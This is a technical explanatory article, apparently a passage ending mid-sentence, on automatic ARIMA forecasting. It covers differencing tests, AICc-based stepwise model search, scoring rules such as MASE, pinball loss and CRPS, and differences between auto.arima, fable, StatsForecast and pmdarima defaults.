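# Automatic ARIMA as a forecasting benchmark, and its limits for quantile and probabilistic forecasts

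## ARIMA models, benchmarks and probabilistic forecasts

Automatic ARIMA forecasts a time series, such as monthly sales or hourly electricity demand, without a human analyst. A program uses the past values of the series to choose a model from a large family of statistical models called ARIMA, then fits it and projects it forward. The best-known implementations are auto.arima, a function in the statistical language R, and AutoARIMA, in the Python library StatsForecast. Researchers who propose a new forecasting method routinely report how it compares with one of these, so automatic ARIMA serves as a benchmark that new methods should beat.

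Many of these comparisons now evaluate a method's uncertainty estimates as well as its point forecasts. Automatic ARIMA produces both, but its probabilistic forecasts rest on additional assumptions and are generally weaker than its point forecasts.

### The parts of an ARIMA model

ARIMA stands for autoregressive integrated moving average. As Hyndman explains in *ARIMA processes* (2001), the approach forecasts with linear functions of past observations, and the goal is to find the simplest model that describes the data adequately.

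An autoregression predicts each value from the values just before it. With one lag, the model is

$$y_t = c + \phi\, y_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t,$$

where $y_t$ is sales in week $t$, $c$ and $\phi$ are constants and $\varepsilon_t$ is a random error. Take $c = 20$ and $\phi = 0.8$ (all coefficients here are chosen for easy arithmetic). The forecast for week 6 is 20 + 0.8 × 114 = 111.2, the forecast for week 7 is 20 + 0.8 × 111.2 = 108.96, and later forecasts sink towards 100, the long-run mean that these two constants imply. The errors are white noise: they average zero, have constant variance and are uncorrelated with one another, so past errors give no linear help in predicting the next.

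Forecasting a fall after four straight rises looks wrong because this autoregression assumes a stationary series, and sales that keep growing are not stationary. A series is stationary if its statistical behaviour does not change over time. *ARIMA* (George, 2025) gives the strict definition, which is that the distribution of any stretch of values is the same whenever the stretch begins.

The usual remedy is differencing, in which the model describes the week-to-week changes in sales instead of the sales figures themselves. Here the changes are 4, 3, 3 and 4, which look much more stable. The word "integrated" refers to adding the predicted changes back onto the last observed value to forecast sales. Some series need a second round of differencing, though Hyndman notes that more than two rounds are rare in practice.

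The moving-average part has a misleading name, since it does not average recent sales. It uses recent forecast errors. If last week's change was larger than the model predicted, some of that surprise may carry over into this week. Combining one autoregressive term, one difference and one moving-average term gives, for the weekly change $w_t = y_t - y_{t-1}$,

$$w_t = 0.5\,w_{t-1} + 0.5\,\varepsilon_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t.$$

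With the first error set to zero to start the calculation, the model runs through the shop's data as follows.

| Week | Sales | Actual change | Predicted change | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 104 | 4 | none | 0 (assumed) |
| 3 | 107 | 3 | 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 0 = 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 110 | 3 | 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 114 | 4 | 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 117 (forecast) | | 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 2 = 3 | |

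For week 7 there is no observed error to carry forward, so the model uses the error's expected value, which is zero. The predicted change is therefore 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, and the forecast is 118.5. After that, the predicted change keeps halving each week, and the forecasts level off at 120.

Seasonal series can be modelled with the same methods applied at longer lags. Suppose another shop sells 50, 80, 60 and 40 units in the four quarters of one year, then 54, 85, 63 and 44 in the next. Quarter-to-quarter changes are large and mostly reflect the time of year. Subtracting sales in the same quarter of the previous year leaves 4, 5, 3 and 4. Seasonal autoregressive and moving-average terms likewise use values and errors from one or more full seasonal cycles earlier, rather than from the previous period.

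The shorthand ARIMA(p,d,q)(P,D,Q)m records all of this. Hyndman and Khandakar (2008), in *Automatic Time Series Forecasting*, the paper that describes auto.arima, write the general model in one line:

$$\Phi(B^m)\,\phi(B)\,(1-B^m)^D(1-B)^d\,y_t = c + \Theta(B^m)\,\theta(B)\,\varepsilon_t$$

- $B$ is the backshift operator, which replaces a value with the one before it: $By_t = y_{t-1}$, and $B^m y_t = y_{t-m}$. The season has $m$ periods, so $m$ is 4 for quarterly data and 12 for monthly data.
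- $(1-B)^d$ takes $d$ ordinary differences, and $(1-B^m)^D$ takes $D$ seasonal ones.
- $\phi(B) = 1 - \phi_1 B - \dots - \phi_p B^p$ holds the $p$ autoregressive coefficients, and $\theta(B) = 1 + \theta_1 B + \dots + \theta_q B^q$ holds the $q$ moving-average coefficients.
- $\Phi(B^m)$ and $\Theta(B^m)$ are the seasonal counterparts, with $P$ and $Q$ coefficients.
- $c$ is a constant. In a model with one difference, a non-zero $c$ gives the forecasts a steady slope.
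- $\varepsilon_t$ is the white-noise error.

In this notation the first shop's model is $(1-0.5B)(1-B)y_t = (1+0.5B)\varepsilon_t$, an ARIMA(1,1,1) with no seasonal part. R puts a plus sign before the moving-average coefficients, whereas SAS's *Notation for ARIMA Models* uses a minus sign, so this model's moving-average coefficient would be 0.5 in R and −0.5 in SAS.

The main task of an automatic procedure is to choose the orders, which are the six whole numbers p, d, q, P, D and Q. Once these are fixed, the program usually estimates the coefficients by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that give the observed series the highest probability density under the model.

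### Benchmarks and their usual companions

An average error of five units might be excellent for one series and poor for another, so it has to be compared with the error of a benchmark. The textbook page *Some simple forecasting methods* uses simple methods as benchmarks, on the grounds that a new method that cannot improve on them is not worth its complexity. According to *Low-hanging fruit*, a textbook chapter on simple forecasts, a study by Morlidge found that half of the forecasts at a range of businesses were no better than assuming no change.

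The naive forecast makes that assumption of no change and repeats the latest observation. The seasonal naive forecast repeats the value from the same season of the previous cycle, so for the quarterly shop it forecasts 54, 85, 63 and 44 for next year and every year after. It has no coefficients to estimate, but it can still produce probabilistic forecasts. *IND-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for industrial time series, uses the seasonal naive forecast as the median and derives the other quantiles from the size of the method's past errors.

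Exponential smoothing (ETS) is a more serious competitor. Its simplest version keeps a running level $\ell_t$ and updates it with each observation:

$$\ell_t = \alpha y_t + (1-\alpha)\ell_{t-1}$$

The forecast for every future period is the latest level. The formula puts a weight of $\alpha$ on the newest observation, $\alpha(1-\alpha)$ on the one before, $\alpha(1-\alpha)^2$ on the one before that, and so on. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and a starting level of 100, the first shop's data give levels of 102, 104.5, 107.25 and 110.6. The forecast lags behind a growing series, so the wider family adds equations for trend and season. With $\alpha = 1$, the method reduces to the naive forecast.

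Exponential smoothing (ETS) and ARIMA models overlap, but neither class contains the other. Hyndman and Khandakar call it a widespread myth that ARIMA is more general. The linear ETS models are all special cases of ARIMA, but the non-linear ones, such as those in which seasonal swings grow in proportion to the level, have no ARIMA equivalent. Many ARIMA models also have no ETS equivalent.

### From point forecasts to joint distributions

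A point forecast is a single number for each future date. A prediction interval is a range that should contain the outcome with a stated probability. A quantile forecast is the value that the outcome should fall below with a stated probability.

Hyndman and Khandakar applied auto.arima to annual US electricity generation from 1949 to 2003. The point forecast for 2004 was 3,969 billion kilowatt-hours, with an 80% interval from 3,908 to 4,030 and a 95% interval from 3,876 to 4,062. The 80% interval leaves 10% of the probability on each side, so its upper limit, 4,030, is also the 90% quantile forecast. Similarly, the upper limit of the 95% interval, 4,062, is the 97.5% quantile forecast.

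The quantiles of one future value together make up its marginal predictive distribution, usually written as a function $F$, where $F(x)$ is the forecast probability that the outcome will be $x$ or less. By default, ARIMA software derives this distribution by assuming that the errors are normally distributed.

Models with different point forecasts can still share a quantile. For the same electricity series, an ETS model gave a 2004 point forecast of 3,900, well below ARIMA's, but its 90% quantile was also 4,030. Models can also have equivalent point forecasts but different prediction intervals. Hyndman and Khandakar point out that this is true of the two models corresponding to each exponential smoothing method, one with errors of constant size and one with errors proportional to the level. Measures of point accuracy therefore cannot show which of the two describes the uncertainty better.

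A marginal distribution describes one future value on its own, while a joint distribution describes several future values together, including how they depend on each other. Suppose demand on each of the next two days is equally likely to be 90 or 110, and a shop holds 210 units for both days. The stock runs out only if demand is 110 on both days. With these same marginal distributions, the probability of running out is one half if demand is always the same on both days, one quarter if the days are independent, and zero if demand is always 110 on one day and 90 on the other.

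Perez-Diaz, Loach and colleagues (2025) prove in *Foundation Model Forecasts* that, for any continuous marginals over two or more steps, there are joint distributions that match them but give different probabilities for events that depend on the whole path. Estimating the risk of a weekly shortage, or the date when a river will first pass its flood level, therefore requires either a joint forecast or an extra assumption about dependence. The same holds for forecasts of several series for the same date.

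A joint forecast often consists of many simulated future paths. Marginal quantiles are easy to compute from these paths but do not contain enough information to rebuild them. A chart of ten yearly 80% prediction intervals therefore does not show a band that contains all ten outcomes 80% of the time. If the errors in different years were independent, the chance that all ten outcomes fall inside their intervals would be 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%. Dependence between years changes that figure by an amount that cannot be calculated from the intervals alone.

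### Scoring the forecasts

For point forecasts a common measure is the mean absolute scaled error, or MASE. It divides the average error of the forecast by the average error that a naive rule would have made on past data. With $T$ past observations and a forecast of the next $H$ values,

$$\text{MASE} = \frac{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\left|y_{T+h}-\hat{y}_{T+h}\right|}{\frac{1}{T-m}\sum_{t=m+1}^{T}\left|y_t-y_{t-m}\right|}$$

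where $\hat{y}_{T+h}$ is the forecast made $h$ steps ahead. In the quarterly example the past seasonal changes were 4, 5, 3 and 4, so the denominator is 4. Suppose a model forecasts 58, 90, 66 and 48 for the third year and the shop sells 60, 88, 69 and 49. The average error is 2 and the MASE is 0.5.

Seasonal naive would have missed by 6, 3, 6 and 5 in that third year, for a MASE of 1.25. Its score can differ from 1 because MASE divides its errors in the new period by its errors in the past. Some benchmarks therefore also divide each method's MASE by that of seasonal naive. *GIFT-Eval-CTX* (2026), which tests forecasting models across 78 groups of data, does this with the average MASE in each group and then takes the geometric mean of the ratios. On that scale seasonal naive always scores 1, and the model in the example would score 0.4.

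The measure is unstable when the history is short. In *Foundation or Formula*, Ebrahim and El-Kotory (2026) simulated monthly series with only two years of history, which leaves twelve seasonal differences in the denominator. For one of their seasonal processes, the denominator's standard deviation across simulations was a third of its average.

MASE is based on absolute error, which rewards forecasting the median of the predictive distribution, whereas squared error rewards forecasting the mean. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) shows how much this can matter with 100,000 simulated forecasts of a volatile, heavily skewed asset value. One forecaster knew the true process and always reported the correct mean, while another always reported 0.05. The informed forecaster had a much lower squared error (5.07 against 7.61), but the constant forecast had a slightly lower absolute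 error (0.96 against 0.97). Gneiting concludes that forecasters must know in advance either how forecasts will be scored or which quantity to report.

For prediction intervals the simplest check is coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside. Over $N$ intervals with limits $L_i$ and $U_i$,

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\{L_i \le y_i \le U_i\}$$

where the symbol $\mathbf{1}$ counts 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. If only 65 of 100 outcomes fall inside 80% intervals, the intervals are probably too narrow. Coverage is a weak test on its own, however. An interval wide enough to hold every plausible value covers everything and informs nobody, and an 80% interval can have perfect coverage even if every miss is on the same side.

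Pinball loss scores a quantile forecast directly. For a forecast $q$ of the quantile at level $\tau$, the penalty when the outcome is $y$ is

$$L_\tau(q,y) = \begin{cases}\tau\,(y-q) & \text{if } y \ge q\\ (1-\tau)\,(q-y) & \text{if } y < q\end{cases}$$

If a 90% quantile forecast is 120, an outcome of 130 is 10 above the forecast and gives a quantile loss of 0.9 × 10 = 9. An outcome of 100 is 20 below the forecast and gives a loss of 0.1 × 20 = 2. The loss weights outcomes above the forecast more heavily because outcomes above a 90% quantile should be rare.

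To see why the true quantile minimises the expected penalty, raise the forecast from $q$ by a small amount $\delta$. If the outcome lies above $q$, which has probability $1-F(q)$, the penalty falls by $\tau\delta$. If the outcome lies below, which has probability $F(q)$, the penalty rises by $(1-\tau)\delta$. The expected change is

$$(1-\tau)\,\delta\,F(q) - \tau\,\delta\,\bigl(1-F(q)\bigr) = \delta\,\bigl(F(q)-\tau\bigr)$$

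Raising the forecast reduces the expected penalty as long as $F(q)$ is below $\tau$ and increases it once $F(q)$ is above $\tau$. The best forecast is therefore the point where $F(q) = \tau$, which is the definition of the $\tau$ quantile. For example, if demand is equally likely to take any value between 30 and 130, the true 90% quantile is 120 and its expected penalty is 4.5. Forecasting 110 or 130 instead raises the expected penalty to 5, and forecasting the median, 80, raises it to 12.5. For the same reason, a shop that loses nine times as much on each unit it runs short as on each unit left over should stock the 90% quantile.

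The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, extends this to a whole predictive distribution:

$$\text{CRPS}(F,y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\bigl(F(x)-\mathbf{1}\{y\le x\}\bigr)^2dx = 2\int_0^1 L_\tau\bigl(F^{-1}(\tau),y\bigr)\,d\tau$$

Here $F^{-1}(\tau)$ is the quantile forecast at level $\tau$, so the second expression is twice the pinball loss averaged over all levels. For a forecast that puts all its probability on one number, CRPS equals the absolute error. For other forecasts, a narrow distribution gets a lower, and so better, score than a wide one if it is in the right place, and a higher score if it is in the wrong place. If the outcome is 80, a forecast spread evenly between 70 and 90 scores 1.7 and one spread evenly between 30 and 130 scores 8.3. If the outcome is 130, the narrow forecast scores 46.7 and the wide one 33.3.

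Published figures usually approximate the integral with a limited set of quantiles, so the result depends on which quantiles are used. Ebrahim and El-Kotory average the pinball loss over the nine levels from 10% to 90%, which leaves out the extreme tails. Scaling also varies. Ebrahim and El-Kotory divide by the denominator of MASE, while Olivares, Wolff and colleagues (2025), in *A More Realistic Evaluation of Cross-Frequency Transfer Learning and Foundation Forecasting Models*, divide total CRPS by the sum of the absolute values of the outcomes. Scores from the two studies are therefore not comparable.

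CRPS is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the distribution they believe. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, caution that different proper scores can rank two imperfect forecasts differently, even with unlimited data. They also note that maximum likelihood estimation amounts to minimising another proper score, the logarithmic score. ARIMA models are usually estimated this way, so evaluating them by CRPS uses a different score from the one used to fit them.

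CRPS also judges each marginal distribution separately. *STIPP* (2026), a study of weather forecasts for the French Alps, describes it as insensitive to the correlation between forecast quantities, and supplements it with the energy score, which compares whole vectors of outcomes. In the two-day stock example, two forecasters would receive the same CRPS for each day even if one put the chance of a shortage at one half and the other put it at zero.

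## How the automatic procedure chooses the orders

Choosing the orders by hand usually means studying plots of a series' autocorrelations, which Hyndman and Khandakar note is considered subjective and difficult to apply. It is also slow, and a business may have to forecast more than a thousand product lines every month with nobody trained to model them. Their algorithm, which auto.arima still follows with some changes, replaces the analyst's judgement with a fixed sequence of steps. It chooses the number of seasonal differences D, then the number of ordinary differences d. It then searches for the values of p, q, P and Q that give the lowest AICc, and decides in the same search whether to include a constant.

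Statisticians had been working on the problem since at least 1982, when Hannan and Rissanen proposed a quick method for stationary series. Their method first fits a long autoregression and uses its residuals as estimates of the unobserved errors. The moving-average terms then become ordinary explanatory variables, so a program can compare many candidate models by standard regression. Gómez extended the method to seasonal models, and in 1998 Gómez and Maravall built it into the program TRAMO, which looks for the model with the lowest BIC, a score similar to AICc whose penalty grows with the length of the series. *TRAMO+, SEATS+, and TSW+*, a guide to a later version, reports that TRAMO and its companion programs became so widely used in routine work that major changes were undesirable for about a decade. Commercial programs such as Forecast Pro also offered automatic ARIMA. Hyndman and Khandakar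 call Forecast Pro's algorithm excellent, but its makers had not documented it in the public literature.

### Why differencing comes first

A standard way to compare fitted models is Akaike's information criterion:

$$\text{AIC} = -2\log L + 2k$$

Here $L$ is the highest likelihood the model can reach on the data and $k$ is the number of estimated parameters. Lower scores are better. Adding a coefficient never worsens the model's best fit to past data, so the second term adds two to the score for each estimated parameter.

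The score can be used to choose p, q, P and Q but not d and D, because software normally computes an ARIMA model's likelihood from the differenced data, so models with d = 0 and d = 1 have likelihoods for different sets of numbers. For example, suppose an analyst converts a series of 55 annual values from billions of kilowatt-hours to millions. Every value is now 1,000 times larger, which adds 2 log 1,000, or about 13.8, to the AIC for each value in the likelihood. The AIC rises by 55 × 13.8 for a model of the levels, but by 54 × 13.8 for a model of the yearly changes. The gap between them changes by 13.8 points, which is easily enough to reverse their ranking, although the models and their forecasts are the same apart from the units. Models with the same differencing all shift by the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change.

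One response is to have the user choose the differencing orders, d and D, as in Minitab's *Methods for Forecast with Best ARIMA Model*. The program then fits every permitted combination of the other orders and keeps the one with the best score.

R's own arima function gets round the problem by treating the values before the start of the series as having mean zero and a very large variance. Hyndman and Khandakar did not use this method to choose d and D because it tends to select too many differences. They argue that over-differencing harms forecasts and widens prediction intervals, though they acknowledge that Hendry disagreed. Their argument holds in the simplest case, where the series is independent noise around a fixed mean, with variance $\sigma^2$. Forecasting the mean then gives an error variance of $\sigma^2$, while differencing the series and forecasting no change gives an error of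 $\varepsilon_{t+1} - \varepsilon_t$, with a variance of $2\sigma^2$.

Hyndman and Khandakar therefore chose the number of differences with statistical tests. A test at the 5% level rejects its null hypothesis only when the evidence against it is fairly strong. The null hypothesis of the Dickey-Fuller test is that the series has a unit root, meaning that it needs differencing, so using this test leads to differencing when the data are ambiguous. They preferred tests whose null hypothesis is no unit root, so that an ambiguous series is not differenced.

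### Choosing the seasonal differences

The 2008 algorithm chose D with the Canova-Hansen test, whose null hypothesis is that the seasonal pattern is stable over time. The algorithm took one seasonal difference if the test rejected that hypothesis. Canova and Hansen had published critical values only for seasons of up to 12 periods. For longer seasons, Hyndman and Khandakar used the formula $0.269\,m^{0.928}$, which closely fitted the critical values they plotted for seasons of up to 365 periods.

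Later versions changed the default twice. An older help page for *auto.arima* lists the Osborn-Chui-Smith-Birchenhall (OCSB) test first, and its null hypothesis is that a seasonal unit root exists. The present default is a measure of seasonal strength. The program splits the series into a trend, a seasonal component $S_t$ and a remainder $R_t$, using a smoothing method called STL, and calculates

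$$F_S = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{\operatorname{Var}(R_t)}{\operatorname{Var}(S_t + R_t)}\right)$$

The program takes a seasonal difference if the seasonal strength, $F_S$, is above 0.64. Suppose a monthly series has a variance of 36 after the trend is removed. If the remainder has a variance of 9, the seasonal strength is 1 − 9/36 = 0.75 and the program sets D to 1. If the remainder has a variance of 16, the strength is 0.56 and D stays at 0.

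Seasonal strength measures something different from the Canova-Hansen test it replaced. That test classifies a large seasonal pattern that never changes as stable, so the 2008 algorithm would normally not difference it, whereas the current rule would. According to the documentation for *unitroot_ndiffs*, a related R function, seasonal strength is not a test for a seasonal unit root but generally works reasonably well.

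Hyndman, Razbash and O'Hara-Wild explain in *R/unitRoot.R*, the code for the differencing steps, that the threshold was set at 0.64 because this value minimised the MASE of auto.arima's forecasts on data from M3 and M4, two large forecasting competitions. Newer scores for auto.arima on those datasets are therefore not entirely independent tests, although tuning a single threshold leaves limited room for overfitting.

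By default, auto.arima takes at most one seasonal difference, and it takes none if the series covers two full seasons or less. The quarterly shop described earlier has eight observations, or two full seasons, so auto.arima would set D to 0 without calculating the seasonal strength, even though an analyst might well subtract last year's sales from this year's.

### Choosing the ordinary differences

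With D settled, the program applies the Kwiatkowski-Phillips-Schmidt-Shin (KPSS) test to the series, after taking the seasonal difference if there is one. The null hypothesis is that the series is stationary around a constant level. The test adds up the deviations from the mean as it moves through the series:

$$S_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t}(y_i - \bar{y}), \qquad \text{KPSS} = \frac{\sum_{t=1}^{n} S_t^2}{n^2\,\hat{\sigma}^2}$$

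In a stationary series, positive and negative deviations soon offset each other, so the running total $S_t$ stays small. A series that trends or wanders stays on one side of its mean for long periods, so the total grows large. For short series, $\hat{\sigma}^2$ is the ordinary variance. For longer ones, it also includes autocovariances, so that short-term correlation is less likely to produce a false finding of a unit root.

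The first shop's five weeks of sales (100, 104, 107, 110 and 114) are too few for a reliable test, but they show the calculation. The mean is 107, the deviations are −7, −3, 0, 3 and 7, and the running totals are −7, −10, −10, −7 and 0. The squared running totals sum to 298 and the variance is 23.2, so the statistic is 298 / (25 × 23.2) = 0.51. This is above the 5% critical value of 0.463, so the program takes a difference. The weekly changes are 4, 3, 3 and 4, and the same calculation gives 0.5 / (16 × 0.25) = 0.125. The test no longer rejects stationarity, so the program stops at d = 1.

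By default, the program takes at most two ordinary differences. If the user supplies regressors, it bases both differencing decisions on the residuals from a preliminary regression.

### Scoring the candidates with AICc

The remaining orders all apply to the same differenced data, so the program can compare them with an information criterion. The 2008 paper describes the search in terms of AIC, but auto.arima now uses AICc by default:

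$$\text{AICc} = \text{AIC} + \frac{2k(k+1)}{n^* - k - 1}$$

The number of usable values, $n^*$, is the length of the series minus $d$, minus a further $m$ for each seasonal difference. The parameter count, $k$, includes the autoregressive and moving-average coefficients, the constant if there is one, any regression coefficients and the error variance. The correction is largest when a model has many parameters relative to the data, and it shrinks as the series grows.

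For the 55 annual values of US electricity generation, auto.arima selects an ARIMA(2,1,2) with drift. The drift, or constant, amounts to growth of about 66 billion kilowatt-hours a year. The model has two autoregressive coefficients, two moving-average coefficients, the drift and the error variance, so $k$ = 6. One difference leaves $n^*$ = 54, and the log likelihood is −283.34. The scores are

$$\text{AIC} = -2(-283.34) + 2 \times 6 = 566.68 + 12 = 578.68$$

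$$\text{AICc} = 578.68 + \frac{2 \times 6 \times 7}{54 - 6 - 1} = 578.68 + 1.79 = 580.47$$

Hyndman and Khandakar's printed output gives 578.67 and 580.46, because the software uses an unrounded log likelihood. The AIC formula in their text omits the error variance from the parameter count, so applying it literally gives an AIC of 576.68. The omission doesn't change how AIC ranks the models, since every model has one error variance, but it does change the AICc correction.

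A random walk with drift, ARIMA(0,1,0), has only two parameters, and its total penalty is 4 + 12/51 = 4.24. The selected model's penalty is 13.79. For the procedure to prefer this model to the random walk, its four extra coefficients had to raise the log likelihood by at least 4.8, half the difference between the penalties.

The model with the lowest AICc may not have the same orders as the process that generated the data. The textbook page *5.8 Estimating the ARMA orders* simulates 100 series of 100 values each from a second-order autoregression with coefficients 0.8 and 0.1. With the search limited to autoregressions, auto.arima chose one lag for 71 series, the correct two lags for 22 and three lags for 7. Adding the second lag lowers AICc only if the log likelihood rises by more than about 1.1. A true coefficient of 0.1 raises it by only about 0.5 on average over 100 values, not counting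 the chance improvement that any extra coefficient brings. Omitting such a weak effect may do little harm to the forecasts, but the selected orders are poor evidence of how the series arose.

### The stepwise search

Once d and D are fixed, there are still many candidate models for a seasonal series. If p and q can each run from 0 to 5, and P and Q from 0 to 2, there are 6 × 6 × 3 × 3 = 324 combinations, or 648 if each is fitted with and without a constant. Fitting all of them takes a long time, so the program starts with four models and then tries models with orders close to those of the best one.

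| Starting model | Non-seasonal series | Seasonal series |
|---|---|---|
| Both kinds of term | ARIMA(2,d,2) | ARIMA(2,d,2)(1,D,1)m |
| Neither kind | ARIMA(0,d,0) | ARIMA(0,d,0)(0,D,0)m |
| Autoregressive only | ARIMA(1,d,0) | ARIMA(1,d,0)(1,D,0)m |
| Moving-average only | ARIMA(0,d,1) | ARIMA(0,d,1)(0,D,1)m |

All four include a constant if d and D add up to one or less. Otherwise none does. The current code, Hyndman's *R/newarima2.R* (2026), adds a fifth starting model, with no autoregressive terms, moving-average terms or constant. The starting model with the lowest AICc becomes the current model, and the program then considers up to 17 variations on it:

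- It raises or lowers one of p, q, P and Q by one (eight variations).
- It changes p and q together by one each, in the same or opposite directions (four variations).
- It does the same with P and Q (four variations).
- It adds the constant or removes it (one variation).

As soon as a variation has a lower AICc, it becomes the current model and the program starts again from there, without first trying the remaining variations. The code tries changes to the seasonal orders before changes to p and q, and this sequence can affect which model the search ends on. The search stops when no untried variation lowers the AICc, or, with a warning, when it reaches a limit of 94 models.

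The default upper bounds are 5 for p and q and 2 for P and Q. The current code also limits p and q to a third of the number of observations. For a seasonal series, both must normally be less than the season length, so each can be at most 3 in a quarterly model.

The program also rejects models that are close to a unit root. For an autoregression with one lag, the polynomial $1 - \phi z$ equals zero at $z = 1/\phi$, so the root is 1.25 when $\phi = 0.8$. As $\phi$ approaches 1, so does the root, and the model becomes almost indistinguishable from one that needs another difference. Moving-average terms also have roots, and if one is too close to 1 in absolute value, the program cannot reliably recover the errors from the observed values.

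Hyndman and Khandakar rejected any model with a root below 1.001 in absolute value, and the code now uses 1.01. For the one-lag autoregression, this lowers the largest permitted coefficient from about 0.999 to 0.990. The change matters more for seasonal terms. A seasonal coefficient of size $\Phi$ at lag $m$ gives roots of size $\Phi^{-1/m}$, so with monthly data the limit on $\Phi$ falls from about 0.988 to 0.887. A monthly model with a seasonal coefficient of 0.9 would have passed in 2008 but is now rejected, however low its AICc.

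The procedure also rejects a model if the numerical fitting fails, on the reasoning that a model that is hard to fit is probably not a good one for the data. Hyndman and Khandakar note that the search still always returns a model, because the starting model with no autoregressive or moving-average terms has no roots that could cause it to be rejected.

The search in the electricity example is short. The data are annual, so there are no seasonal orders to choose. The program selected the first starting model in the table, ARIMA(2,1,2) with drift, because none of the other starting models or the nine possible non-seasonal variations was valid and had a lower score. The selected model also passes the root check comfortably, as its smallest autoregressive and moving-average roots are about 1.52 and 1.10 in absolute value, respectively.

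### What the shortcuts can miss

A stepwise search finds a model that is better than its neighbours, but not necessarily the best overall. Suppose a series depends only on its value four periods earlier, the user has not told the program that it is seasonal, and the model with no terms has an AIC of 100. One, two or three autoregressive terms barely improve the fit, so the penalty for extra terms raises the AIC to about 102, 104 and 106. The fourth term captures the dependence and lowers the AIC to 90.

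| Autoregressive terms | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIC (illustrative) | 100 | 102 | 104 | 106 | 90 |

If moving-average terms are equally unhelpful, the first starting model, with two autoregressive and two moving-average terms, scores about 108. The search therefore selects the model with no terms, finds that every variation scores worse, and stops without trying the model that scores 90.

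The second shortcut is an approximate likelihood. By default, auto.arima uses it for series with more than 150 observations or a season longer than 12 periods. The program sets the unknown errors at the start of the series to zero, as in the worked table for the first shop, and chooses the coefficients that minimise the sum of squared errors. During the search it scores each candidate by

$$\text{AIC} \approx a + n^*\log\hat{\sigma}^2 + 2k$$

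with the AICc correction added afterwards. The constant $a$ is the same for all candidates. When the search is over, the program refits the winner by maximum likelihood. It moves to the runner-up only if the winner turns out to be invalid under the exact calculation, so it does not check whether the exact scores would have ranked the leading models differently.

R Works' *Down a Rabbit Hole with ARIMA Models* (2025) illustrates both shortcuts with an hourly electricity series. The author used auto.arima and then fable, a newer R package with a very similar algorithm, and the two chose quite different models. The table gives AICc values from fable for four models, and the root mean squared error (RMSE, the square root of the average squared error) of their forecasts for the held-out final 24 hours.

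| Model | How the author found it | AICc | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA(2,1,1)(1,0,1)24 | auto.arima's choice, refitted in fable | 15,582.16 | 4.95 |
| ARIMA(2,1,1)(0,0,2)24 | fable, full search | 15,588.58 | 5.19 |
| ARIMA(0,1,4)(0,0,2)24 | fable, stepwise search | 15,598.55 | 5.04 |
| ARIMA(0,1,3)(0,0,2)24 | Trial and error | 15,606.03 | 4.95 |

The stepwise search in fable stopped at a model that scored more than 16 points worse than another model the same software could fit. Moving from one to the other requires changing all four orders, including p by two and q by three, and no single permitted step does that.

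The full search did better but still missed the best model in the table, even though that model was within the search limits. It probably missed the model because it used an approximate likelihood. The author had switched off only the stepwise search, and a season of 24 hours is long enough to trigger the approximation by default.

The forecasts almost coincide when plotted, and the model with the worst AICc had practically the same error as the one with the best. A single day is too short to rank the models, but it shows that models 24 AICc points apart can produce point forecasts that look almost the same.

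The auto.arima documentation recommends switching off both shortcuts when there is only one series to analyse and time to spare. The defaults are meant for fast work on many series. In one small comparison, the course notes *ARIMA Models* report 0.24 seconds for the default search on a non-seasonal series and 1.06 seconds for the full search with exact likelihoods. The gap widens for long seasonal series. The full search does not always find a different model. In the textbook page *8.9 Seasonal ARIMA models*, both settings select ARIMA(0,1,3)(0,1,1)4 for a quarterly retail series.

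By default, the full search in auto.arima covers only models in which p, q, P and Q add up to five or less, which leaves 96 of the 324 combinations of orders. The stepwise search does not have this limit. Its first seasonal starting model, ARIMA(2,d,2)(1,D,1)m, is excluded from the full search because these four orders add up to six. Switching off the stepwise search can therefore produce a worse model unless the user also raises the limit.

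### Defaults in different software

"Auto-ARIMA" is often the only description of the method in published comparisons, but it can refer to several programs. The table compares the main defaults of auto.arima, from the R package forecast, with those of fable and the Python libraries StatsForecast and pmdarima.

| Default | auto.arima | fable | StatsForecast | pmdarima |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | AICc | AICc | AICc | AIC |
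| Test for d | KPSS | KPSS | KPSS | KPSS |
| Rule for D | Seasonal strength | Seasonal strength | Seasonal strength | OCSB test |
| Search | Stepwise, up to 94 models | Stepwise | Stepwise, up to 94 models | Stepwise |
| Limit on p + q + P + Q | 5, full search only | 6, any search | 5, full search only | 5, full search only |

The first three are closely related. fable's documentation gives the same thresholds as auto.arima for switching to the approximate likelihood, and *unitroot_options*, which covers its differencing rules, gives the same 5% level for the KPSS test and the same 0.64 threshold for seasonal strength. The main difference is that fable also applies its limit on the total number of terms to the stepwise search. In the hourly electricity example, its stepwise search ended on a model with six terms, so it could not have added another without removing one. Nixtla's *module statsforecast.arima*,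 the documentation for StatsForecast's AutoARIMA, lists nearly the same arguments and default values as auto.arima.

pmdarima differs in two ways that affect the selected model. According to the documentation of aeon, a Python toolkit that includes a wrapper for it, the default score is AIC without the small-sample correction. Three years of monthly data leave 24 usable values after one seasonal difference. On that series AICc adds 4.9 points to the score of a model with six parameters and 1.2 to one with three, so a larger model that wins narrowly in pmdarima may lose in auto.arima.

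The other difference is the OCSB test, which favours differencing when the evidence is weak. Hyndman and Khandakar wanted to avoid this bias.

A user's settings can matter more than any of these differences. AutoARIMA's default season length is 1, which means no season. If a researcher runs it on monthly data without changing that value, the benchmark is a non-seasonal ARIMA model, with no seasonal difference or seasonal terms. The same happens in R if the data's frequency is not set.

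## What the procedure does with regressors

A price cut or a public holiday can change a shop's sales in ways that past sales don't predict. Automatic ARIMA can use such information only if the user supplies it as regressors, and it does not choose among them. According to the textbook page *9.2 Regression with ARIMA errors in R*, the user must specify the predictors, and auto.arima then selects the ARIMA model for the errors. In the source code, *R/newarima2.R* passes the same regressors to every model in the search. The search therefore keeps useless regressors and cannot add useful ones that the user left out.

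### A regression with ARIMA errors

With $r$ regressors, the model is

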